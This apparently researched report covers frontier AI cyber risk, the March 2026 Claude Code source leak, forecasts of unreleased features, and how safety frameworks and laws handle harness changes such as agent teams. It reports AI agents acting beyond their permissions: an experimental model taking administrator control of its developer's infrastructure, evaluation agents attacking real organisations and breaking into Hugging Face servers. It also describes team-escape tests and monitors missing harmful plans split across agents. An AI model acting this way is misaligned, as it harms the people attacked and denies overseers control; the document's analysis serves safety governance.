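Access is also unequal, and the people who need it most may not be approved. Hugging Face's own responders could not use frontier models to deal with the attack on the company, according to Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted by ITPro. The safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's questions from an attacker's. Goller thinks Daybreak Blue fixes this, and it may for organisations that join before an emergency. The partners OpenAI named in August included Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco, large firms that are to use the models to protect their customers. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program has no department to apply for them. OpenAI has since offered defenders $1 billion in Daybreak credits, which helps them pay for access but doesn't help them get approved.

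A model held back from the public can still harm those who use it. An experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, and staff did not notice immediately, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. OpenAI now isolates such models more strictly, encrypts their saved copies and requires them to pass an alignment test before staff can use them.

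Approved outsiders face the same risk. AISI disclosed that, in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other two. AISI's staff are about as well qualified as anyone to handle such models, but they had given the agents internet access without telling them explicitly what uses were allowed.

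Limiting a model to a small group reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but those users often have the fewest safeguards and the most dangerous tasks. Limited access works best when the vendor also supervises the group closely, as OpenAI eventually did with its long-horizon model. The vendor can then learn about failures while they are still few and withdraw the model if necessary.

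## What traces of unreleased features say about release dates

Developers and journalists often read hidden code as a preview of a vendor's next releases. The agent teams feature seems to support this, since Anthropic offered it to users thirteen days after kieranklaassen described the disabled function. The leak of Claude Code's source two months later allows a larger test, because it exposed many unreleased functions at once that can be compared with what Anthropic has released since.

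### The leak of 31 March 2026

On 31 March, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a file that its staff use for debugging. Axios reports that the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, which held nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of source code. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, noticed it and posted a link. Within hours, other developers had copied the code to GitHub and were analyzing it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, describes a similar accident in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its source.

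Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no customer data or credentials. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX told Nolan that someone had probably taken a shortcut past the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed them. *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, from Engineer's Codex, reports that Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer who works on Claude Code, also attributed the leak to developer error but blamed the team's process rather than an individual.

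Anthropic had copies of the code taken down from GitHub, but it couldn't remove every copy. One developer rewrote the program in Python with help from OpenAI's Codex. Another published a copy with the safety instructions removed and the experimental functions unlocked. People who ran that copy may have used some functions before Anthropic released them, though anything that depended on Anthropic's servers would probably have failed.

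Axios gives three examples of the flagged functions that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, appeared fully built but hadn't shipped: a review of the latest session that lets Claude carry lessons into later ones, a "persistent assistant" that keeps working while the user is idle, and remote control from a phone or another browser. Axios adds that Anthropic had already rolled out remote control for Claude Code, so even this short list mixed released and unreleased functions.

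### Eight functions and what became of them

The table follows eight functions up to 10 November 2026. A "research preview" counts as a release, because users could try the function.

| Function | First public trace | Official release | Wait | Later state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent teams | 23 January | 5 February | 13 days | Experimental and off by default |
| Ultraplan (planning in the cloud) | 31 March | Between 3 and 10 April | 3 to 10 days | Anthropic removed it |
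| Buddy (a virtual pet) | 31 March | By 9 April | At most 9 days | Anthropic removed it on 9 April |
| Voice input | 31 March, after release | By 5 March | None | Still in use |
| Remote control | 31 March, after release | By 5 March | None | Still in use |
| Memory consolidation ("dream") | 26 March | None known in Claude Code | At least 229 days | A similarly named function in another product |
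| Kairos (an always-on assistant) | 31 March | None under that name | At least 224 days | Some parts and several similar products released |
| Coordinator Mode | 31 March | None under that name | At least 224 days | Similar functions released |

The evidence that Kairos, dream and Coordinator Mode have not been released is good but incomplete. Anthropic doesn't mention them in its weekly notes from 23 March to 11 September or announce them in its changelog entries from mid-October to 10 November. But the weekly notes also leave out Buddy, which did reach users, so a small or quiet release of the other features could have gone unnoticed too.

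### The functions that came out quickly

Ultraplan moved planning from the user's computer to Anthropic's servers. When the user typed a command in the terminal, Claude drafted a plan in a cloud session. The user could then comment on the plan in a browser and run it there or send it back to the terminal. *Claude Code Digest* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's documentation, already described the command on 3 April. Anthropic presented Ultraplan as a research preview in *Week 15 · April 6–10, 2026* (2026). According to The Decoder, it required version 2.1.91 of Claude Code, only three version numbers after the leaked version.

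Anthropic later withdrew Ultraplan. The notice *Ultraplan is no longer available* applies to the command, a keyword that triggered it and an option in the approval menu. Anthropic refers users there to ordinary plan mode or a cloud session, and notes that research previews may change or disappear in response to feedback. A trace of Ultraplan therefore correctly predicted a release, but would have misled anyone who planned to rely on the feature for years.

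Buddy was an April Fools' joke in which Claude Code assigned each user a creature from one of 18 species. *Claude Code Hidden Features*, a page on the fan site Claude Buddy Checker, reports that Anthropic removed Buddy in version 2.1.97 on 9 April without a changelog entry, and that more than 511 developers signed a petition. The page is unreliable on other points, since it claims that Buddy was the only leaked feature to ship publicly and still lists Ultraplan as internal. Its account of the removal may be right, but no Anthropic document confirms the date.

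Voice input and remote control were already public. Engineer's Codex counted a "full voice command mode" among the unshipped features. Yet according to the release notes reproduced in *Claude Code Changelog* (2026), an update on 5 March expanded voice input from 10 languages to 20 and let users name their remote-control sessions. The leaked voice mode may have gone further than dictation. If it didn't, analysts mistook a flag on a public feature for a sign of a future one, an easy mistake because vendors often leave flags in place after launch. Anthropic was still changing both features in the autumn.

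### Kairos and the products that resemble it

Kairos attracted the most attention. Engineer's Codex describes it as a mode in which Claude Code runs in the background and gets the prompt "anything worth doing right now?" every few seconds. It decides whether to act or stay quiet. It has tools to send the user notifications and files and to watch for changes to a project on GitHub. It also keeps a log that it can't erase and reorganises its memory at night.

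Engineer's Codex calls Kairos fully built, while Techzine's *Claude Code leak exposes many of Anthropic's secrets* states that it "does not yet exist". Both can be right, since Engineer's Codex is describing code and Techzine a product. But Engineer's Codex goes too far in promising that a user can close a laptop on Friday and find on Monday that Kairos has worked all weekend. Programs normally stop when a laptop sleeps, so the work could continue only on another machine, and nothing in the article shows that it would.

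Kairos also has no single release date because it isn't a single function. In *KAIROS*, yitianlian describes it as an umbrella for several functions with separate flags, including channels, GitHub events and push notifications. Anthropic could release any of these without the rest:

- **Channels** let outside messages and alerts flow into a running session, so Claude can respond while the user is away. The Decoder's *Anthropic turns Claude Code into an always-on AI agent* gives version 2.1.80 as the minimum, so users had this part before the leak.
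- **Push notifications** to a user's phone arrived in the week of 13–17 April. They tell the user that a long task has finished or that Claude needs an answer.
- **Routines**, which Anthropic (2026) introduced on 14 April, start an agent in the cloud on a schedule, after an event on GitHub or when another program asks for it. They overlap with Kairos's scheduled work and its watch on GitHub, but a condition set beforehand starts each run. Kairos was supposed to look for work itself.

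Two later products come closer to an assistant that takes the initiative. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag* describes as an always-on assistant in the workplace chat service Slack. It follows conversations, remembers context and speaks up without being asked. On 21 October, Anthropic unveiled Claude Duet, an agent app "designed to act as a proactive assistant", according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*.

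Duet sends a morning briefing, looks through the user's connected apps and reports what needs attention. Unlike the leaked Kairos, it is a separate app for professionals and small businesses, and it checks every few hours instead of every few seconds. It runs on a virtual machine in the cloud, so it can keep working while the user's laptop is off. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet* reports that the preview is open only to subscribers in the United States who join a waiting list.

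Duet also shows how much work a release can involve besides the main function. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、能動型AIエージェント「Claude Duet」発表 Meta「Muse」と競合* (2026), the agent waits for approval before it sends a message, pays for something, signs a document or deletes anything. It refuses to trade securities or move money between financial accounts even with approval, and a separate classifier is meant to keep it from sharing card numbers. The published descriptions of Kairos mostly cover what it could do, so they give little basis for judging whether Anthropic had finished, or even started, this kind of work by March.

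Recording Duet as the release of Kairos would be wrong, because Anthropic may have reused Kairos's code, borrowed the idea or built Duet independently. Determining which would require the source code of both, and Duet's code runs on Anthropic's servers, where outsiders can't read it.

Outsiders can't easily track progress on Kairos itself either. According to *Kairos*, a guide to Claude Code's internals, a build-time flag that removes the code from the public program and a permission on Anthropic's server both control the feature. A search of today's public version would therefore find little or nothing whether Anthropic had abandoned the project or was about to launch it.

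### Memory consolidation and Coordinator Mode

Traces of the dream function appeared before the leak. On 26 March, *Anthropic tests 'auto dream' to clean up Claude Code's memory* (Sawers, 2026) described a feature that periodically rewrites what Claude has stored about a user's projects, since old notes become outdated or contradict each other. The blog post *Does Claude Code Need Sleep* reported that Claude Code's memory menu listed the feature as "off" and that users couldn't turn it on. A server-side flag controlled it, and by default it would run at most once every 24 hours and only after at least five sessions.

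Months after the menu entry appeared, Anthropic had still not documented the function for Claude Code. Such an entry looks like a strong sign that a release is near, because a vendor normally has no reason to show users something they can't have. The personal website Mythos (no relation to the model) describes a `/dream` command that starts the same process by hand, but calls it undocumented. Some users may therefore have the function without an announcement from Anthropic.

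In May, Anthropic used a similar name for what may be a different feature. It held its Code with Claude event on 6 May and, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve* (2026), made announcements there about Managed Agents, its service for running agents in the cloud. Claude Malaysia Community's *Live Community Pulse* (2026) lists among them a research preview called "Dreaming", which it says lets agents explore possible actions before committing to one. If this is accurate, Dreaming is a planning aid and shares only a name with the function that tidies memory. But the community page may have misunderstood the announcement, so it remains uncertain whether the two are the same feature.

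Coordinator Mode has the opposite problem, because too many released functions resemble it. In the leaked mode, one Claude directed several workers, which agent teams already did in February. At the May event, Anthropic announced a public beta in which a lead agent in Managed Agents delegates to specialists, and later that month it added dynamic workflows to Claude Code. The changelog of 22 October uses the word "coordinator" for the older way of building teams in Managed Agents. Any of these could have developed from the leaked mode, but a shared word and a similar design aren't enough to identify which.

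### When all that leaks is a name

Names of unreleased functions are weaker evidence than working code. People found such names in the code of Meta AI's website in February 2026 and in Google's coding program Antigravity in October. According to Mynavi News, Meta opened a personal agent called Muse to users in the United States on 8 September. That was about seven months after the February discovery, but it was a delay only if one of the names referred to Muse. Outsiders can't establish that without error messages, settings or other text explaining what a function does. The Antigravity names were found too recently for the functions' absence from the product to mean much.

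Model names in Claude Code's leaked source were only partly reliable for predicting releases. Techzine found references to Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.8. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 about two weeks after the leak. Its weekly notes up to September never mention Sonnet 4.8, but they record the arrival of Sonnet 5 around the start of July. A prediction based on the leak would have been right about a new Sonnet but wrong about its version number. Anthropic may have renamed the model, replaced it or only reserved the number.

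### Does finished-looking code ship sooner?

After the leak, the website gentic.news estimated how likely various features were to ship. It based the estimates on how much of each feature's code was present, how much of it was placeholders and how well it connected to the rest of the program. Kairos ranked first at 82%, ahead of multi-agent teams (74%), Buddy (61%) and Ultraplan (55%).

The results nearly reversed this order. Ultraplan and Buddy reached users within ten days, while Kairos hadn't appeared under its own name after seven months. Agent teams had been public since February, so that prediction was for a feature already released, unless the entry meant some further team function. The site also gave no deadline, so its 82% for Kairos can't be proved wrong.

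A more basic fault with the number is that, on the same page, gentic.news gives 82% as both Kairos's "code readiness" and its likelihood of shipping. Readiness is only one condition for a release. Unlike a joke pet, an assistant that calls a model every few seconds could be finished and still cost too much to offer, or Anthropic might not yet trust its judgement.

The reports of these traces may also be unreliable. gentic.news and Claude Buddy Checker list completely different source files for Kairos. A large feature can span many files, so both lists could be right, but a reader can't assume that either site worked directly from the leaked code.

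### Estimating the delay

Of the three features that shipped, Buddy took at most 9 days, Ultraplan 10 and agent teams 13, for an average of about 11 days. Based on these three alone, a forecaster might expect a newly found feature to ship in under two weeks.

This leaves out every function that is still waiting, and those have the longest waits. Kairos hasn't failed to provide data. It has shown that its wait is longer than 224 days. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they use survival analysis to include them. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, calculates the share S(t) that is still waiting after t days:

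S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

There is one factor for each waiting time, up to t, at which something shipped. In each factor, n is the number of functions still waiting just before that time and d is the number that then shipped. Voice input and remote control stay out of the calculation, since they were already public. That leaves six functions:

| Days since first trace | Still waiting just before | Shipped | Estimated share still waiting |
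|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 1 (Buddy) | 83% |
| 10 | 5 | 1 (Ultraplan) | 67% |
| 13 | 4 | 1 (agent teams) | 50% |
| 14 to 224 | 3 | 0 | 50% |

Half of the functions shipped within two weeks, and the other half still hadn't shipped seven months later. The median time to release isn't useful here, because the estimated share of unreleased functions drops to exactly 50% on day 13 and stays there. The average of 11 days covers only the functions that shipped.

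The method also handles recent discoveries. Suppose someone had found a seventh function 11 days before the cut-off and it was still unreleased. It would count among the unreleased functions on days 9 and 10 and then drop out, since nobody knows whether it will still be unreleased on day 13. The final share still unreleased would be 6/7 × 5/6 × 3/4, or about 54%. Counting the new function as a failed prediction would be premature, and ignoring it would discard 11 days of data.

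Six functions are far too few for a precise answer. If each had the same independent chance of shipping within two weeks, three successes out of six would fit a true chance anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The functions also aren't independent, because all six come from one company and four were first seen in the same leak. Without Buddy, whose release was tied to a calendar date, three of the remaining five (60%) did not ship within two weeks.

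What counts as a match has an even larger effect. A forecaster might accept Duet as Kairos (204 days), Dreaming as memory consolidation (41 days) and the orchestration beta in Managed Agents as Coordinator Mode (36 days). All six functions would then have shipped, with a median wait of about 25 days. Accepting Routines as Kairos instead cuts the wait for Kairos from 204 days to 14. The same evidence can support "half never came out" or "everything came out within six weeks", so a forecaster has to decide what counts as a match before looking at the results.

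### Why discovered features give a distorted picture

**Outsiders may discover a function some time after the vendor builds it.** Anthropic may have had the team function in its program for weeks before kieranklaassen searched version 2.1.19. All the functions first noticed in the March leak got the same first date, although some could have been a few days old and others a year. The measured wait therefore depends partly on when outsiders looked. A discovery date can show that a function existed by that day, but it is little help in working out how long the vendor took to finish it.

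A leak also overrepresents features that stay hidden for a long time. If a vendor starts two features every month and hides one for a month and the other for ten months, its code on any given day will contain about one quick feature and ten slow ones. Slow features make up half of what the vendor builds but about 91% of what a leak exposes. People who check every new version find more of the quick features, so waits measured from a leak aren't directly comparable to those measured from regular searches.

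**The unreleased features that outsiders find are a biased sample.** Outsiders notice functions with readable names and interesting purposes, and they can't find code that runs only on a server. A leak shows more, including some tools that were never meant for customers, such as Anthropic's Undercover Mode. Another is Magic Docs, which Engineer's Codex describes as a function in the staff version that updates marked documents while the program is idle. Counting such tools as "still waiting" treats them as late products. It would be better to estimate first whether a function is likely to ship at all, and then how long that will take.

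**People remember the successes.** Agent teams became well known because Anthropic released them. If it had dropped the idea, few people would still discuss the January analysis. The table is skewed in the same way, since journalists wrote about the functions that seemed most exciting. Of the four functions first seen in the leak, two shipped within ten days. If no others did so among the 44 build-time flags in the narrower count, the share would be under 5%.

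**A leak may change the schedule.** Once competitors know about a feature, a vendor might hurry to launch it first. The vendor might also delay, rename or drop the feature because of the reaction. Ultraplan appeared three days after the leak, which is very little time to finish and document a cloud service, so Anthropic had probably planned the preview already. Nobody outside the company knows what the schedule for Kairos was, so the leak's effect on it can't be measured.

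### Forecasts that use release dates

A trace is evidence that someone had built at least part of a feature by a certain date. It doesn't show that the feature is reliable or safe, or that the vendor will release it. For example, in the first days after agent teams launched, some teammates still couldn't receive messages.

Forecasts that treat a public release as the moment when AI gained a capability usually date it too late. Anthropic had code for agent teams at least 13 days before users got them, and code for an assistant that acts on its own initiative at least 204 days before Duet. A trace gives an earlier date, but it only shows that work had begun by then. But code doesn't prove that staff had a useful tool, so a forecaster who counts Kairos as a capability from 31 March may date it too early.

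A forecast question should therefore specify whether it is about a feature's code appearing, its research preview starting or its being turned on by default. Code for agent teams in Claude Code existed by 23 January, and the research preview began on 5 February. Anthropic continues to develop the feature, and Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that a version first seen on 17 November made it work with another option called Code Mode. Anthropic still hadn't turned agent teams on by default that month.

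A question's wording should also describe what the feature does. "Will Anthropic release Kairos by the end of 2026?" could get a "no" just because the name is different, even though many users already have something similar. Release also differs from availability. For Ultraplan, "released by the end of April" would be true, but "available in November" would be false.

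## When a new or held-back feature must be assessed and reported

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and let users turn on agent teams the same day. If its safety testers had tested only single agents, their results would have been incomplete at release.

A safety assessment measures what a model can do with a particular harness, set of tools, budget of tokens or time, and set of safeguards. When a vendor later enables a feature, some of those conditions change, even though the weights stay the same. The vendor's own safety framework and a few recent laws determine whether it must then test the model again.

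A new feature can make an assessment out of date without making the model more capable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists arguments the company could use to show that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, can't cause severe harm. One is that the model has no access to the output channels it would need. If an update let agents message each other, OpenAI would have to check that argument again, even if a team of agents were no better at hacking than one agent.

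The same problem arises when a vendor lifts a filter for approved customers. If the vendor has already measured the model's ability with its filters off, those capability results still hold. But the safety argument now depends on who the customers are and how well the vendor has checked them. OpenAI lists this "trust-based access" separately from refusals and monitoring, and trust-based access needs different evidence.

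### Testing with the strongest harness

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. If the model fails a dangerous task in a weak harness, testers learn little about what a determined user could achieve with a better one.

OpenAI aims to approximate everything an attacker could get out of a model. Its testers are supposed to use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, the testers should also try fine-tuning the model, because attackers could do the same.

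"Presently available" doesn't cover a harness that will exist in three months, and it is ambiguous about one that the vendor has built but not released, such as Claude Code's team function in January. Testers should include functions the vendor has already built, even if attackers don't have them yet, because skilled users can patch the program or, like Carlini, build a substitute. The vendor also knows better than anyone that those functions may soon be public. Testers should also include any stronger harness likely to appear before the next assessment.

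Tests of single agents can also miss rare successes. If an agent has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task in one attempt, a tester who runs it 20 times will see no success about 82% of the time, and may conclude that the model can't do the task. If an update then lets one request start 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

Ruling out a danger takes far more runs. To be 95% confident that 100 attempts have less than a 10% chance of producing a success, testers would need about 2,840 single runs without a success. They could instead run 29 teams of 100 agents without a success, which uses almost the same number of agents and would also reveal successes that depend on agents sharing what they have found. The calculation for single runs assumes that attempts are independent. Extra attempts would help less than calculated here if they tend to fail for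 the same reasons, and could help more if agents coordinate.

OpenAI accepts that its tests can't anticipate everything. It treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", follows new techniques and promises to reassess its evaluations "as needed". But it sets no deadline for reassessment and doesn't list the techniques that would require it.

### Safety margins

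A safety margin is the gap between the result at which a developer acts and the result at which it thinks serious danger begins. If a developer expects better harnesses to add ten points to a hacking score before the next assessment, it should start strengthening its safeguards at least ten points below the danger level.

Those ten points are hard to estimate. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams nearly doubled success on one kind of task and halved it on another, with almost no change on average, so a margin based on the average would be close to zero. A developer should instead use the gain on tasks that resemble the danger being assessed, and choose a figure near the top of the plausible range, because a team only has to help with one dangerous task to cause harm.

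Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for severe risks, required the company's testers to forecast informally how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next full round of tests. These forecasts are easy to get wrong, but they at least make testers consider what the model's harness will look like in a few months.

OpenAI's margin covers a different source of error, uncertainty about its current model. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it complies with frontier AI laws, explains that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It did so with Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of new test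 results and expert assessments. The margin gave OpenAI 25 days of extra caution before it confirmed the Critical rating.

Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safety and security measures before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, the point at which it expects a capability to pose severe risks without such measures. In April 2026 it added a second kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in some areas of risk.

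### What triggers a new assessment at each company

**OpenAI** has the most explicit trigger. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must assess a new or changed deployment if it could plausibly take a model across a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already covers the risks. Three of OpenAI's examples could cover a team feature:

- a change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as "significant new features", that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable;
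- an agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including "significant agents deployed only internally";
- an incremental update with an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

Enabling teams on an unchanged model can therefore count, as can giving them only to staff. But each example depends on a judgement about size. When it is unclear whether the framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, makes the final decision. OpenAI also has to guess what a team can do before testing it, in order to decide whether a threshold is plausibly within reach.

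The assessment required also depends on the model's existing rating. OpenAI has already given Astra its highest rating for cybersecurity, so a team feature couldn't push it over another threshold in that area. The company would only have to check whether its safeguards still worked. For a weaker model, a team feature might raise the rating to a higher level.

OpenAI announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would change its Preparedness Framework to unify its safeguards across training and deployment. It gave no date for the change, and the April 2025 version was apparently still the newest available in late November. In that version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, and that it planned to halt further development of a model that reached Critical in cybersecurity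 until it had specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it described the safeguards such a model requires. This may be the specification the framework calls for, but without a revised framework, outsiders can't tell what would trigger the next review.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by staff and external release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. Adding a team feature to a released model doesn't move it to a new stage. OpenAI also says it evaluates whether its protections are sufficient for a model's "capabilities and access", and a team can increase both, but the post doesn't make clear whether such a change would require another review.

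An earlier proposal, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's eventual goal is a full safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind engineers prepare for aircraft and nuclear plants. The proposed requirement wouldn't apply to harness updates, because they involve no training.

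The original version of **Anthropic**'s Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set capability levels with required safeguards for each, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced much of this structure in version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), which it published on 24 February, 19 days after it released agent teams.

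Version 2.2 still applied when agent teams came out. It called for a full assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power combined with improvements in training methods) or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Agent teams had no effect on the first condition and could have counted towards the second only as part of six months of improvements.

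The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It is organised around a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, with rules for when the reports appear, what Anthropic can redact and how external reviewers examine them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic planned to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Regular reports let Anthropic assess many small changes together, whether or not any of them would have triggered a test alone. However, customers could use a new feature for months before the next report. It is unclear whether enabling teams would bring a report forward.

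In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, **Google DeepMind** aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Turning on the teams feature would have met neither condition, although the three-month interval could have led to a test soon afterwards.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. The company runs early-warning evaluations and a broader assessment in which it identifies risks, analyses a model's capabilities and decides whether the risks are acceptable. It is unclear whether a harness change alone would trigger this process. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall, but describes the new governance section as thin and criticises the framework's continued reliance on internal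 judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind would therefore use its own judgement in a borderline case such as a team feature.

### What the frontier AI laws require

GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for frontier AI law in California, New York and the European Union, so the laws inherited some of the frameworks' uncertainty about what counts as a significant change. The laws also apply to smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May, OpenAI (2026) uses the legal threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A team of agents that could help someone cause $5 billion in damage would matter under the legal definition but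 fall well below the damage threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

**The EU's Code of Practice** for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk". Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a safety and security report on each such model, and must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their argument for accepting the risks. One example in the code is a material change in a model's capabilities from access to additional tools.

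OpenAI's account of this duty gives somewhat different examples, including further training after the main training run, serious incidents, and cases where the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems "materially increase risk". The last example fits a team feature well. OpenAI would update the report after completing a risk assessment, but sets no deadline for the update.

For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. The first condition leaves a lot of room for interpretation, because someone who considers capability a property of the model's weights could conclude that a team feature didn't change the model's capabilities.

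**California's SB 53**, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. They must also publish a safety framework and explain in it how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

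California thus lets each large company define what counts as a substantial modification and expects it to follow its own definition, which can be hard to find. The Frontier Governance Framework is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53, but its main trigger for updating reports covers only models subject to the EU AI Act, and it has no separate test for a substantial modification in California. It also mentions "lighter-touch" evaluations after the release of an updated model, or when OpenAI has reason to think that a model's risks may have materially changed.

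SB 53 also covers some use inside a company. Under the law, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, so a feature reserved for staff doesn't trigger a public report. However, large developers must send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule. The public doesn't get these summaries. OpenAI says its framework covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

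New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI names the California law and the EU code as examples of laws its framework is meant to satisfy, but does not explain how it would treat a harness update under the New York law or Illinois's SB 315. It is unclear whether either state would require a new report for such an update.

Older laws can apply even when no reporting rule does. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit claims a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI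 replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The state still has to prove these allegations. But the attack came from an internal evaluation, and one of the models involved had never been public. If the state wins, a vendor could be liable for carelessly testing an unreleased agent feature even if no frontier AI law required it to report that feature.

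### One update under every rule

Suppose a vendor assesses a model working as a single agent, then updates the harness so that one request can start a hundred agents, which divide up the work and message each other. The weights, price per token and filters stay the same. Claude Code's dynamic workflows and Kimi K2.5's swarm already work at this scale.

Several parts of the old assessment may no longer hold. A hundred agents can make many more attempts in the same time and work through far more material than fits into one context window. A monitor that reads each agent's work separately may see only harmless pieces of a harmful plan. A limit on each agent's hourly activity now allows a hundred times as much per request, unless the vendor also limits the whole team.

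The table shows how each rule would apply to this update, assuming customers get it and the model is powerful enough to fall under that rule.

| Rule | What the answer depends on | Does the update count? | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Whether the update could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | Probably, if OpenAI considers the feature significant | The Safety Advisory Group; the public for major deployments |
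| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | The timing and scope of Risk Reports | Unclear before the next regular report | The public, with redactions |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | The company's own judgement of the risk | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU Code of Practice | Whether the update materially undermines the argument for accepting the risks | Yes, if it materially increases risk | The AI Office |
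| California's SB 53 | Whether this is a "substantially modified version" of the model | Unclear, because the company sets the test | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act | Its rules on changes to a model, from January 2027 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Its rules on changes to a model | Unclear | Unclear |

The EU code is clearest because it requires signatories to consider how people use a model and what tools it has. Under California's SB 53, a vendor could argue that it has modified a separate program, not the model. The opposite argument is that customers never use the weights alone, so a harness that greatly changes what customers can do in effect modifies the model. The law's wording fits the vendor's argument better, since it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it.

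If the vendor gave the hundred-agent harness only to its staff, California wouldn't require it to publish a transparency report. The feature could still appear in the vendor's summaries for the Office of Emergency Services if the vendor had assessed its catastrophic risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could also apply, because it covers significant internal agents. Outsiders might learn nothing in either case. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", and it may redact them.

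### Whether safety tests have used teams

None of these rules guarantees that testers used a team when they first assessed the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the best available scaffolds, which could include a team, but it doesn't mention teams. It is unclear whether Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 for dangerous capabilities or OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra used teams of agents. When OpenAI announced the Critical rating, it said Astra can find and exploit flaws "with the right tools and access" and without a person guiding each step, which could describe one agent or many.

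Test scores also may not reflect what a team of agents can do. In OpenAI's ExploitGym evaluation in July, agents got into Hugging Face's servers by working together without authorisation, but the teamwork didn't improve their scores.

OpenAI has since used teams in at least one kind of safety test. In its post of 18 November, it describes having teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems, reach the live internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This tests whether OpenAI's barriers hold against a group. It can't replace a test of dangerous capabilities, because it doesn't measure how much more a customer could do with a team than with one agent.

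To judge whether a system card's results apply to a team feature, a reader would mainly need to know the number of agents, whether they could exchange messages, and the total budget they shared. A developer that omitted the budget could report that a team did no better than one agent when each member had only a small fraction of the single agent's tokens. Equal budgets are fair for comparing designs, as in Kim and colleagues' study, but someone who wants to know the most harm a team could do should let it use as large a budget as a well-funded attacker would.

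### Should every harness change lead to a new assessment?

Testing every change would remove the need to guess which ones matter, and small changes can add up to a large one. An assessor might have considered each change Anthropic made to subagents and messaging between May and November 2026 to be minor, but together they allow much larger groups of agents to work for longer without a person.

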